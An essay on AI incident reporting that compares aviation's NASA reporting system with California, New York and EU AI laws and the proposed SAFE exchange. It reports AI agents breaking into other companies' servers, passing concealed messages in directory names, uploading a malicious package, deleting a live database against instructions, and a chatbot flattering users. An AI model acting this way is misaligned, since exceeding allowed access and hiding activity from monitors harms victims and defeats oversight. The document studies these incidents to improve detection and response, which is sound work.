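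When an incident becomes public, the main costs to the operator are usually lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose an AI company discovers an incident that will cost it $10 million if it becomes public. Hiding the incident risks an extra fine of $1 million, the most that California's AI law allows for one violation. If the chance of exposure is *d*, hiding it costs the company *d* × $11 million on average, while reporting it costs $10 million for certain. Hiding it is cheaper unless *d* is above 10/11, or about 91%. A fine of $10 million would lower that threshold to 50%.

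Real companies have other reasons to be open, including conscience and the damage from a failed cover-up. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their agents' break-ins. But the example shows why a fine works much better when someone else might reveal the incident. Legally protected employees and evaluators working inside the company both raise *d*.

Looking harder for incidents can also create liability. If a company searches its logs and finds ten break-ins, it may have to report all ten, and lawyers may later demand the results of the search. A company that never searches can truthfully say it knows of none. Its agents may keep breaking into other people's systems, but much of the harm falls on the victims.

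### Why pilots report to NASA

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this accident.

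The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely if their reports went to NASA, which cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. NASA has run the system since April 1976 with FAA funding. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let the system's analysts hold jobs with the FAA or the airlines.

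Anyone can file a report, including pilots, cabin crew, mechanics, air traffic controllers and members of the public. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for clarification, so the report has to identify the reporter at first. NASA then removes the names and other identifying details, returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, and destroys the original. The returned slip is date-stamped, so the reporter can later prove that the report was filed on time.

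That proof matters because the FAA offers limited immunity. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says that the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot meets several conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
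- The pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot became aware of it or should have done.

Confidentiality has exceptions too. NASA passes information about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and information about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names attached. In all other cases, the FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them for enforcement. It can still act on a violation it learns about in some other way, and the waiver helps in those cases.

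Suppose the FAA has a 10% chance of learning about a pilot's mistake from radar or a controller, and would suspend the pilot's licence for 60 days if it did. Filing a report with NASA doesn't raise that chance, because NASA keeps the pilot's name secret, and the FAA waives the suspension for pilots who file. Filing therefore saves the pilot six days of suspension on average in return for perhaps half an hour's work. If the FAA had no other way of finding out about the mistake, the waiver wouldn't benefit the pilot.

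Pilots seem to understand this, and AOPA, a pilots' association that offers legal help, says they often file to obtain the waiver. The FAA, in its guide to the ASRS database, thinks that reports meant to minimise the reporter's own blame are becoming the exception as people gain confidence in the system. AOPA's lawyers presumably hear mostly from pilots who fear a penalty, so their impression may not be true of everyone who files.

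A report can also be useful when nothing serious happened. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina describes flying through a corner of restricted airspace in California. The controller had told him to "remain clear", but another radio call blocked part of the message, and he thought he had permission to enter. He reported the incident to NASA because the same misunderstanding could happen to someone else with worse results.

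NASA publishes many of the reports without names in a searchable database and includes excerpts in a monthly newsletter. If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing airport sign, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it but has no power to order the repair. In response to one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would repaint, enlarge and move a marking that pilots could mistake for part of a taxiway.

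### What the number of reports means

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. The aviation news service AIN (2025) reported an average of 11,000 a month for 2025. In February 2026 the system received 8,846 reports. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of them, and air traffic controllers sent 3%. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports.

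These figures are a poor measure of how often things go wrong. Controllers file fewer reports than pilots, but they also have a separate reporting programme with its own protections. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, most likely because the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. A similar fall during normal traffic would be ambiguous. When reports to a different aviation programme declined in the first half of 2025, its organisers suggested possible causes including better safety, the season and lower employee participation.

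The FAA advises against using ASRS data to estimate trends or how common different events are. Some people have never heard of the system, others see no reason to use it, and NASA does not investigate whether the accounts are accurate. But the FAA considers the reports very useful for identifying hazards that need further study. A single report can be enough to reveal a misleading chart, because anyone can then check the chart.

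### What flight recorders add

Airlines also collect data that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline routinely analyses recordings from ordinary flights. NBAA (2025), a business aviation association, describes the aim as identifying hazards and trends. Software can check thousands of landings and count how many were too fast, including those where the crew noticed nothing unusual.

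Recorders are also more accurate than pilots about what the aircraft did. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far they dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the recorded distance. But a recorder could have shown only where Accascina flew, not why he made his mistake. He made it because a few words were missing on the radio and because of what he took their absence to mean.

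Airlines therefore combine the recordings with reports from staff. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report problems to their company and the FAA. The FAA's *Safety Management System (SMS) and Voluntary Safety Programs* says neither will use an accepted report to punish them. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* quotes the FAA's view that much of this information "would otherwise be unobtainable".

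| | Reports from people | Flight-data programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Best at finding | Misunderstandings, confusing procedures, hazards on the ground | Exact movements, repeated small deviations |
| Can miss | Anything people don't notice or don't want to admit | What the crew thought, and anything the sensors don't measure |
| Can measure how often events happen | No | Yes, for the flights and events it covers |

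Automatic recording removes the pilot's choice about whether to report, but someone still has to agree to record and analyse the flights. AVweb's *FOQA* describes how pilots and airlines strongly resisted the programmes, fearing that the FAA would use the data to punish them, that journalists or others would obtain it under freedom of information law, and that lawyers would demand it in civil cases. Fear of misuse has remained one of the main reasons for not joining, particularly among small operators. AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale, because the logs needed to prevent the next incident can also contain the evidence a victim needs to sue.

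### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of the state laws to require developers of the most capable AI models to report dangerous incidents. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, it covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
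- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version set a threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final text adopts California's definition but gives companies less time to report. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the deadline at 72 hours and reports that the state has already opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

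Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI, such as software that selects job applicants, to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate EU duty to report serious incidents. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, and those rules also determine who has to report.

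| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None in addition | 10 days for a death, 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Set by each member state |
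| Protection for employees | Its own rules | State employment law | EU whistleblower directive |

SB 53 as signed in 2025 also lets members of the public report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. Victims therefore don't have to rely on the company to report it, but they do have to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Someone whose server has been attacked may not know that an AI model did it, let alone whether the model deceived its developer. In the EU, anyone who believes that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority.

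California's whistleblower rules cover the employees most likely to know about a danger, those whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The rules protect these employees when they report something they reasonably believe breaks the law or creates a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and tell the reporter each month what they are doing about the concern. An engineer in another department who finds the same danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations.

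The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much these definitions leave out. OpenAI's agents got into another company's production systems, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below SB 53's billion-dollar threshold for catastrophic damage. The deception clause might have applied, since the agents interfered with OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI could have argued that their behaviour did not materially increase catastrophic risk. A duty to report such break-ins would have to cover unauthorised access itself, whether or not anyone was injured.

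Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls this the first such requirement in any US state. The audits could make it more likely that someone discovers an incident a company has hidden or overlooked, but that depends on whether the auditors examine logs or only written procedures.

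### Can a duty reveal what nobody has noticed?

These laws cannot make a company report an incident it doesn't know about. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic learned of its agents' break-ins months after the first one, and only because it searched its logs after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. Even if SB 53 had covered these incidents, a shorter deadline would have made little difference.

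*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, examined whether reporting rules trigger a response to the incidents they are meant to catch. Its framework applies eight criteria in order, including whether AI helped cause the incident, whether the incident is on a short list that always needs an urgent response, whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents, how severe the harm is, and whether it can spread across borders. The possible outcomes are a full international response, an alert to other countries, or no action.

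The researchers applied the framework to ten incidents. Five needed a full response, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool. Two needed an alert, and the framework discarded the other three.

The ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues studied were already public, and nine had entries in the AI Incident Database, so the study did not test how many hidden incidents a legal duty would uncover. They use "under-detection" for cases where a rule fails to flag an incident, even if somebody knows about it. They based their criticisms of SB 53 and the EU's AI Act on a comparison of the laws' wording with their framework, and did not score each law separately on the ten incidents.

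Still, the paper gives good reason to think the objection is too broad. Often one party knows about the danger and another sees the harm, but neither can connect the two. Suppose a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The developer may have the conversation in its logs but never learn of an attack, while the police investigating it may not know the attacker used AI. Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry. They note that developers, who can see most hazards at this early stage, have the least institutional incentive to report them.

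A law that requires reports only of confirmed harm doesn't help here, because the developer cannot confirm the harm. The World Health Organization (WHO) avoids this problem with smallpox by requiring countries to report every case. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar rule for a list of AI events, such as stolen model weights, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They read SB 53's deception clause as the only trigger of this kind in either law.

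OpenAI's internal systems allegedly flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, but the company did not alert the authorities. The framework excluded this case because the AI had not helped cause the attack. A duty to report credible threats might have helped, but many violent conversations are fiction or venting, so police could also have received many false alarms.

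Rules that apply to each incident separately can miss harm that builds up. At its peak, xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image might seem too minor for an international response, but together they did serious damage. DORA, the EU's rules for banks' computer failures, requires banks to combine related incidents with the same cause. It also uses thresholds a bank can check, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or a failure lasting over 24 hours.

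Other harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a rule that required a report whenever such signs were present would require reports constantly. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal level and requiring a report when the rate rises abnormally. With 800 million weekly users, an increase from 0.07% to 0.09% would mean another 160,000 people a week, even if no single conversation looked alarming. Developers would first have to agree on what to count and then measure it continuously, because otherwise each company would in effect choose its own normal level.

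The test has weaknesses beyond its small sample. Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok images and the psychological harm qualified for a full response once they assessed the cases as a whole, but that neither reached the required severity in any single category on their scale. It's hard to see how both results follow from the same rules, so the outcome probably depended on the assessors' judgement, which the authors acknowledge can vary.

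One of the paper's cases also supports the objection. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered a set of Russian influence campaigns that used generative AI. According to the paper, even complete access to every developer's data would not have revealed the pattern, so no reporting duty on developers would have helped.

A reporting duty can bring together facts that different people already have, but it doesn't make anyone search for new ones. It may discourage searching if each discovery brings a reporting deadline and possible lawsuits. Lawmakers could counter this by also requiring developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs. Sidhu and colleagues identify the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting as a significant gap.

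### SAFE, the industry's proposal

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face break-in became public, a group of technology companies proposed a voluntary system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Hugging Face among the contributors to the draft, along with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat. They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members.

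SAFE would cover much of what the laws leave out. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report any case in which an AI system accesses another organisation's systems without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. They would also report certain near misses. Members would have to report an incident even if it injured no one, and even if the model's reasoning treated the target as a simulation, as Claude's did when it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI.

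Members would have to notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, and security, legal and investigative constraints could hold back the 30-day report. Members would preserve the agent's prompts, actions, permissions and credentials so that investigators could reconstruct what happened.

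Near misses may be the most useful incidents to report. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the security specialist Jacob Krell points out that companies don't publish cases in which an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through. Other companies running similar agents could learn from these cases, much as TWA's pilots could have learned from the United crew's narrow escape.

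SAFE differs from ASRS more than its supporters' comparison suggests. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as analysing flight accidents, but NASA sends accident reports elsewhere and concentrates on lesser incidents. ASRS relies on people's accounts and generally doesn't investigate them. SAFE would preserve logs, which would bring it closer to a flight-data programme. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software around an AI agent could serve as its flight recorder. SAFE would also collect reports from organisations, whereas ASRS takes them from individuals, so an engineer whose employer decided not to report an incident would still need a whistleblower law.

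Another weakness is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a member of the alliance when it published the draft, so the system would not have bound the two companies whose agents had prompted it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and an open channel for the public. That seems sensible for AI too, since a legal duty can reach companies that refuse to join a voluntary exchange, which can still collect near misses that no law covers.

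### Should AI companies get the same protection as pilots?

The SAFE draft offers no formal safe harbour, but its backers expect companies to take part because security teams already share information about attacks. However, admitting that its own agent carried out an attack is more embarrassing for a company than warning others about an outside hacker, so companies may not share these incidents.

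Accascina agrees with SAFE's supporters that companies need somewhere to disclose failures without each report leading to a lawsuit or a scandal. His main concern is who would run it. NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in the outcome, runs ASRS, while SAFE would depend on its members and admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". He proposes keeping individual reports confidential but making the lessons public by default, with narrow exceptions that outsiders can review. Otherwise a company might withhold a warning to avoid embarrassment and claim it did so for safety. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in other industries, also treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as an important part of the design.

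Justin Philip Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina's article, doubts that legislators or voters would accept immunity for AI companies after the summer's disclosures. He also contrasts AI with aviation, where controllers and radar operators can see an aircraft in the wrong place without a report from the pilot. The public knew nothing about the AI incidents until the companies chose to disclose them. Accascina called this a very good point and answered that SAFE would at least create a common record where none exists.

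Flores's point about visibility also weakens the case for copying the FAA's waiver. The waiver attracts pilots because the FAA might discover the mistake anyway. If an AI company's agent breaks into a system and the victim notices nothing, as happened with at least two of Anthropic's victims, immunity gives the company little reason to come forward. Whistleblowers, auditors and embedded evaluators would make immunity more attractive by making discovery more likely.

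Immunity from fines would also leave companies exposed to lawsuits and lost customers, which probably worry them most. SB 53 fines a developer for failing to report an incident rather than for the incident itself, so a company that reports on time has no fine to escape. A narrower protection would prevent anyone from using a SAFE report as evidence against the company that filed it, while leaving victims free to sue and to demand the underlying logs. The FAA similarly promises not to use a pilot's report against the pilot, but still acts on what it learns from other sources. Victims would also need to hear about the incident promptly, because someone who doesn't know about a break-in cannot ask a court for the logs.

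## Which infrastructure lessons carry over to AI

The SAFE proposal borrows mainly from aviation. Other industries have collected reports in different ways, with mixed results, and two studies have compared these methods to see what the AI industry could copy.

### What worked in other industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes each reporting system by seven design choices.

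| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning to prevent harm, or holding someone accountable for it |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the danger has developed | A hazard, exposure to the hazard, a near miss or actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or required by law |
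| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What follows a report | Sharing information, publishing it, an audit or regulatory action |

Wei and Heim advise against using one system for both learning and accountability, because few companies will volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them for it. But sending reports to an independent body doesn't ensure participation. The US railroad regulator copied the pilots' reporting system and also had NASA receive the reports, yet only 23 of 800 railroads took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, since they compete fiercely and have almost no trade unions, which help run some of the aviation programmes. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 paper on AI governance, adds another condition from aviation, that investigators should be separate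 from the regulator, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

Reporting can be nearly complete under good conditions. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the Federal Aviation Administration, whereas the median study of drug side effects found that only 6% were reported. At least ten systems besides the main one feed the aviation database. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. But the number of channels may matter less than the fact that a bird strike is easy to recognise and the pilot is rarely to blame.

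The best evidence that a legal duty to report reduces harm comes from data breaches. After US states required companies to report breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. The narrow definitions in the AI laws could leave similar gaps.

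In the CSET report *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) argue for combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. They cite New York's hospitals, where the state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary scheme received 176 reports from the state over a similar period.

That is a 63-fold difference, but it probably exaggerates the effect of the legal duty. The voluntary scheme covered only death, permanent harm and severe temporary harm, and the state may have counted milder events too. Car crash figures have a similar weakness, because the earlier count is of investigations and the later one is of reports. The US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driving assistance between 2016 and 2021, then recorded 522 in under two years after ordering manufacturers to report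 them. A duty very likely brings in more reports, but these figures can't show how many more.

Wei and Heim also chose industries that already had robust reporting systems, so their sample provides little evidence about those where reporting never took hold. Both studies deal mostly with incidents somebody has already noticed. Whether anyone will notice an AI incident depends on how closely it resembles the hazards familiar in these industries.

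### How an AI agent differs from a fallen line

Unlike a fallen wire, which lies in plain view, an AI agent can hide its activity. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents that broke into Hugging Face passed messages to one another by encoding them in directory names, where few people would look. Concealment mainly weakens telemetry, because the agent may be able to influence the records the operator relies on. It also weakens reports from users who see only the agent's account of its work. It matters less to an outsider who measures the effects, such as unexpected traffic arriving at a server.

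To date, the concealment has been far from complete, and an agent's chain of thought can give a clearer warning than a relay gets from a power line lying on asphalt. One of those agents wrote in its chain of thought, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope."

A caller can also tell a dispatcher where a wire is, but an AI agent can act in many places. Over a few days, OpenAI's agents were active on the company's own package server, in an application hosted by the cloud company Modal and on dozens of Hugging Face servers. Each victim sees only part of what such an agent does, which weakens public reports and monitoring by individual firms, although more victims also means more witnesses. Suppose an agent probes 300 firms and each has a 1% chance of recognising and reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 95%, and the average number is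 three. But if three reports go to three different places, each recipient has a single odd complaint and can't see a pattern.

A shared center for reporting AI hazards would help. In the United States, the Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the right agency.

A fallen power line normally belongs to one utility, which can cut the power. An AI agent may have no owner that a victim can identify, and then reports from the public or third-party monitors reach no one who can stop it. Ordinary users face a milder version of this problem. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81% of consumers with a faulty product had told the retailer or service provider, while 26% had told the manufacturer and 10% had told a government agency. The nearest seller of an AI product may be an app company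 that uses several developers' models, so a complaint may never reach the developer who could fix the fault.

People can respond to every fallen power line in the same way, by staying away and reporting it. AI agents, however, combine tools, data and other agents as they work. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the conditions behind an incident may therefore never have existed during development or testing. This makes it harder to teach the public what to look for, and it makes alarms built from past cases less reliable.

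*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares 487 public records of events involving AI agents with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, but the registry includes 92 failures without one, 87 of which did real harm. In one, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. A developer that tuned its monitors only on InjecAgent would not have prepared them for such failures. The registry can't show how common these failures are, because it contains only what people chose to disclose.

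### Records that investigators can search again

AI operators have one large advantage over power utilities, which is that they can search old logs for hazards they had not thought of at the time. If a fallen wire on dry asphalt draws no measurable current, engineers have no record of the fault to review.

OpenAI's investigation shows how useful reading agents' logs can be. The hacking test that led to the break-in had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Investigators found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198. OpenAI could therefore watch most closely when an agent has spent a long time on a task that may be impossible. Software can do much of this reading. Anthropic has extended its log review to most of its internal use of frontier agents.

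However, the records have to contain the right information and be kept long enough. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months but does not prescribe fields for the tools an agent called, what it wrote to its memory, or which tasks it handed to other agents. An attacker who gradually plants instructions in an agent's memory might go unnoticed for longer than six months. But an incident report that includes fuller logs could leak private data or attract attackers.

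### Looking for an odorant

Odorant works because it travels with the gas, anyone can smell it, people know what it means and they know whom to call. An identifier attached to an AI agent could also let people know whom to call but, like a car's number plate, it would show who is responsible without showing that anything is wrong.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose an identifier for each instance of an agent, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and history. The identifier could link to a legally responsible person or company, whose name a trusted intermediary might hold and release only to authorised bodies. A fingerprint of the underlying model would not be enough, because it can't distinguish between agents built on the same release (*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, 2026). *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls a link to accountable humans "thin"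 identity, and uses "thick" for an identity that would let the law hold the agent itself liable. Thin identity is enough for a victim who needs to reach someone who can shut the agent down.

Cost and privacy are the obvious objections. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged such schemes too new to assess, and listed expense, integration with existing systems and tampering as open problems. Chan and colleagues add that a leak could expose users, that less anonymity could deter whistleblowers, and that thieves could steal identifiers. A voluntary scheme might also attract less trustworthy participants. Chan and colleagues cite research on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, which found its certified sites significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

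The agents that most need to be identified are the least likely to show a genuine identifier. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with other users' credentials, which would have led anyone tracing them to the wrong people.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent without its cooperation. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive marker in material the agent is about to read and notes the time. It then asks AI companies to search their logs from a short period around that time for the marker. A company that finds it can identify the account behind the agent.

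An invented reference number is enough if the agent's owner isn't trying to hide. A criminal could use software to reword everything before the model reads it, so Chocron and colleagues also use markers that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or habits of speech. Any one of these markers appears in many innocent conversations, so the company looks for a secret combination of them.

Suppose each property appears by chance in 10% of ordinary sessions, independently of the others. If the authority plants five properties and the company requires at least four, about 0.046% of unrelated sessions will match, or roughly five if the time window contains 10,000 sessions. If the authority plants nine and the company requires at least seven, the rate falls to three in a million, and a false match among 10,000 sessions becomes unlikely.

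Hugging Face could in principle have left such a marker for its intruder in July and had every large developer search for it. That would have worked only if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts. The method also works only if the victim has already noticed the agent, and it can't trace a model running on its owner's own machines.

Identifiers and markers don't help anyone perceive the hazard. The closest equivalent to a smell may be a plain notice that the agent has deleted files or contacted an unfamiliar server, sent by software the agent doesn't control. Chan and colleagues propose a similar layer that flags risky actions for a person to review, but they warn that people may ignore the flags if there are too many.

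### A channel for people who deal with agents

Someone who notices a misbehaving agent needs somewhere to report it. Chan and colleagues suggest a system that would take reports from people, firms and other agents that have dealt with the agent. It would be most valuable for agents that run on private machines, because no AI company can monitor those.

The EU has some channels for reporting AI risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a scientific panel can alert the authorities to EU-wide risks, and that companies building on a general-purpose model can complain to the EU's AI Office about its provider. These channels suit suspected rule-breaking better than emergencies, such as when a firm has an intruder on its servers and needs to find the operator within hours. Most of the world has fewer such channels, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026)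 finds that the vast majority of AI deployments fall outside any incident reporting framework.

Machine-written reports could also overwhelm an open channel, since language models make convincing ones easy to produce. Suppose the channel receives 200 genuine reports and 20,000 fabricated ones a month, and each takes 15 minutes to assess, as water complaints did in Cincinnati. Assessing them all would take about 5,050 hours, the work of about 30 full-time staff. A filter that rejected 99% of the fabrications and kept 90% of the genuine reports would cut the work to 95 hours, but it would lose 20 genuine reports. Someone who learned how the filter worked could also write reports that get past it.

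Chan and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring anyone who files a report to prove that they are a real person. That would reduce the volume of reports but could deter employees who fear retaliation. A gentler approach would be to accept anonymous reports but prioritize those with checkable evidence, such as an agent's identifier or a server log.

### Four cases

A channel can be the main way to detect a hazard only if it receives a signal, someone recognises the signal in time, and that person can reach someone able to act. The best channel therefore varies from one AI hazard to another.

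Public reports could be the main way to detect a sudden change in a popular chatbot if users can see the change, as they could when ChatGPT began flattering them. Millions of people use the chatbot, they know which company to complain to, and that company can restore the old version. The company still has to work out whether complaints rose because the chatbot changed or because people used it more. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends estimating exposure and harm separately, which here means counting complaints per thousand answers rather than in total. If the new version is wrong in ways that users can't see, the developer has to rely mainly on its own tests.

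When an agent gets into a stranger's server, the operator's telemetry should be the main way to detect it. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing, so operators can't safely wait for victims to call. The operator can see the agent's commands, and often its reasoning, before any damage is done, and can stop the agent without first finding out who owns it. The victim's alarms are a necessary backup, because the operator may overlook the evidence or fail to see its significance, as OpenAI did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

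*Someone misuses a downloaded model.* The operator is the person misusing the model, so neither telemetry nor a complaint to the operator will help. If the person instead rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, the company has logs linked to an account, and Chocron and colleagues' markers could work. On a private machine, third-party monitoring has to be the main channel, mostly because the others fail. Banks, platforms and security companies can recognise the same fraud or attack across many victims, even if none of the victims knows that AI was involved. They can warn people and close accounts, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. If the misuse is preparation for a single large attack, there may be no earlier victims to learn from.

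*A dependent user slowly comes to harm.* The user may value the chatbot too much to complain, and each conversation may look harmless. The developer's telemetry could be the main way to detect this harm if it tracks signs over weeks instead of judging one message at a time. Suppose a monitor flags 2% of ordinary conversations and 10% of conversations with users in trouble. If the developer looked for users with at least five flags in 60 conversations, it would pick out 73% of those in trouble and only 0.7% of everyone else.

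Even at that low rate, the monitor would wrongly flag about 5.5 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users. If 560,000 users were really in trouble, only about 7% of flagged users would be among them. The developer could reasonably respond to a flag by changing how the chatbot answers or suggesting human help, but not by calling the police. Following people's conversations for months would also intrude considerably on their privacy.

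Relatives and doctors could confirm individual cases if they had somewhere to report them. The reporting of pesticide poisoning offers a model, since pesticides can also harm people who never handled them. Wei and Heim describe a US network in which doctors, hospitals, laboratories and poison control centres send reports that pass from local to state and national systems. A doctor who treats a patient for delusions could ask about chatbot use and report a suspected link without having to prove that the chatbot caused them.
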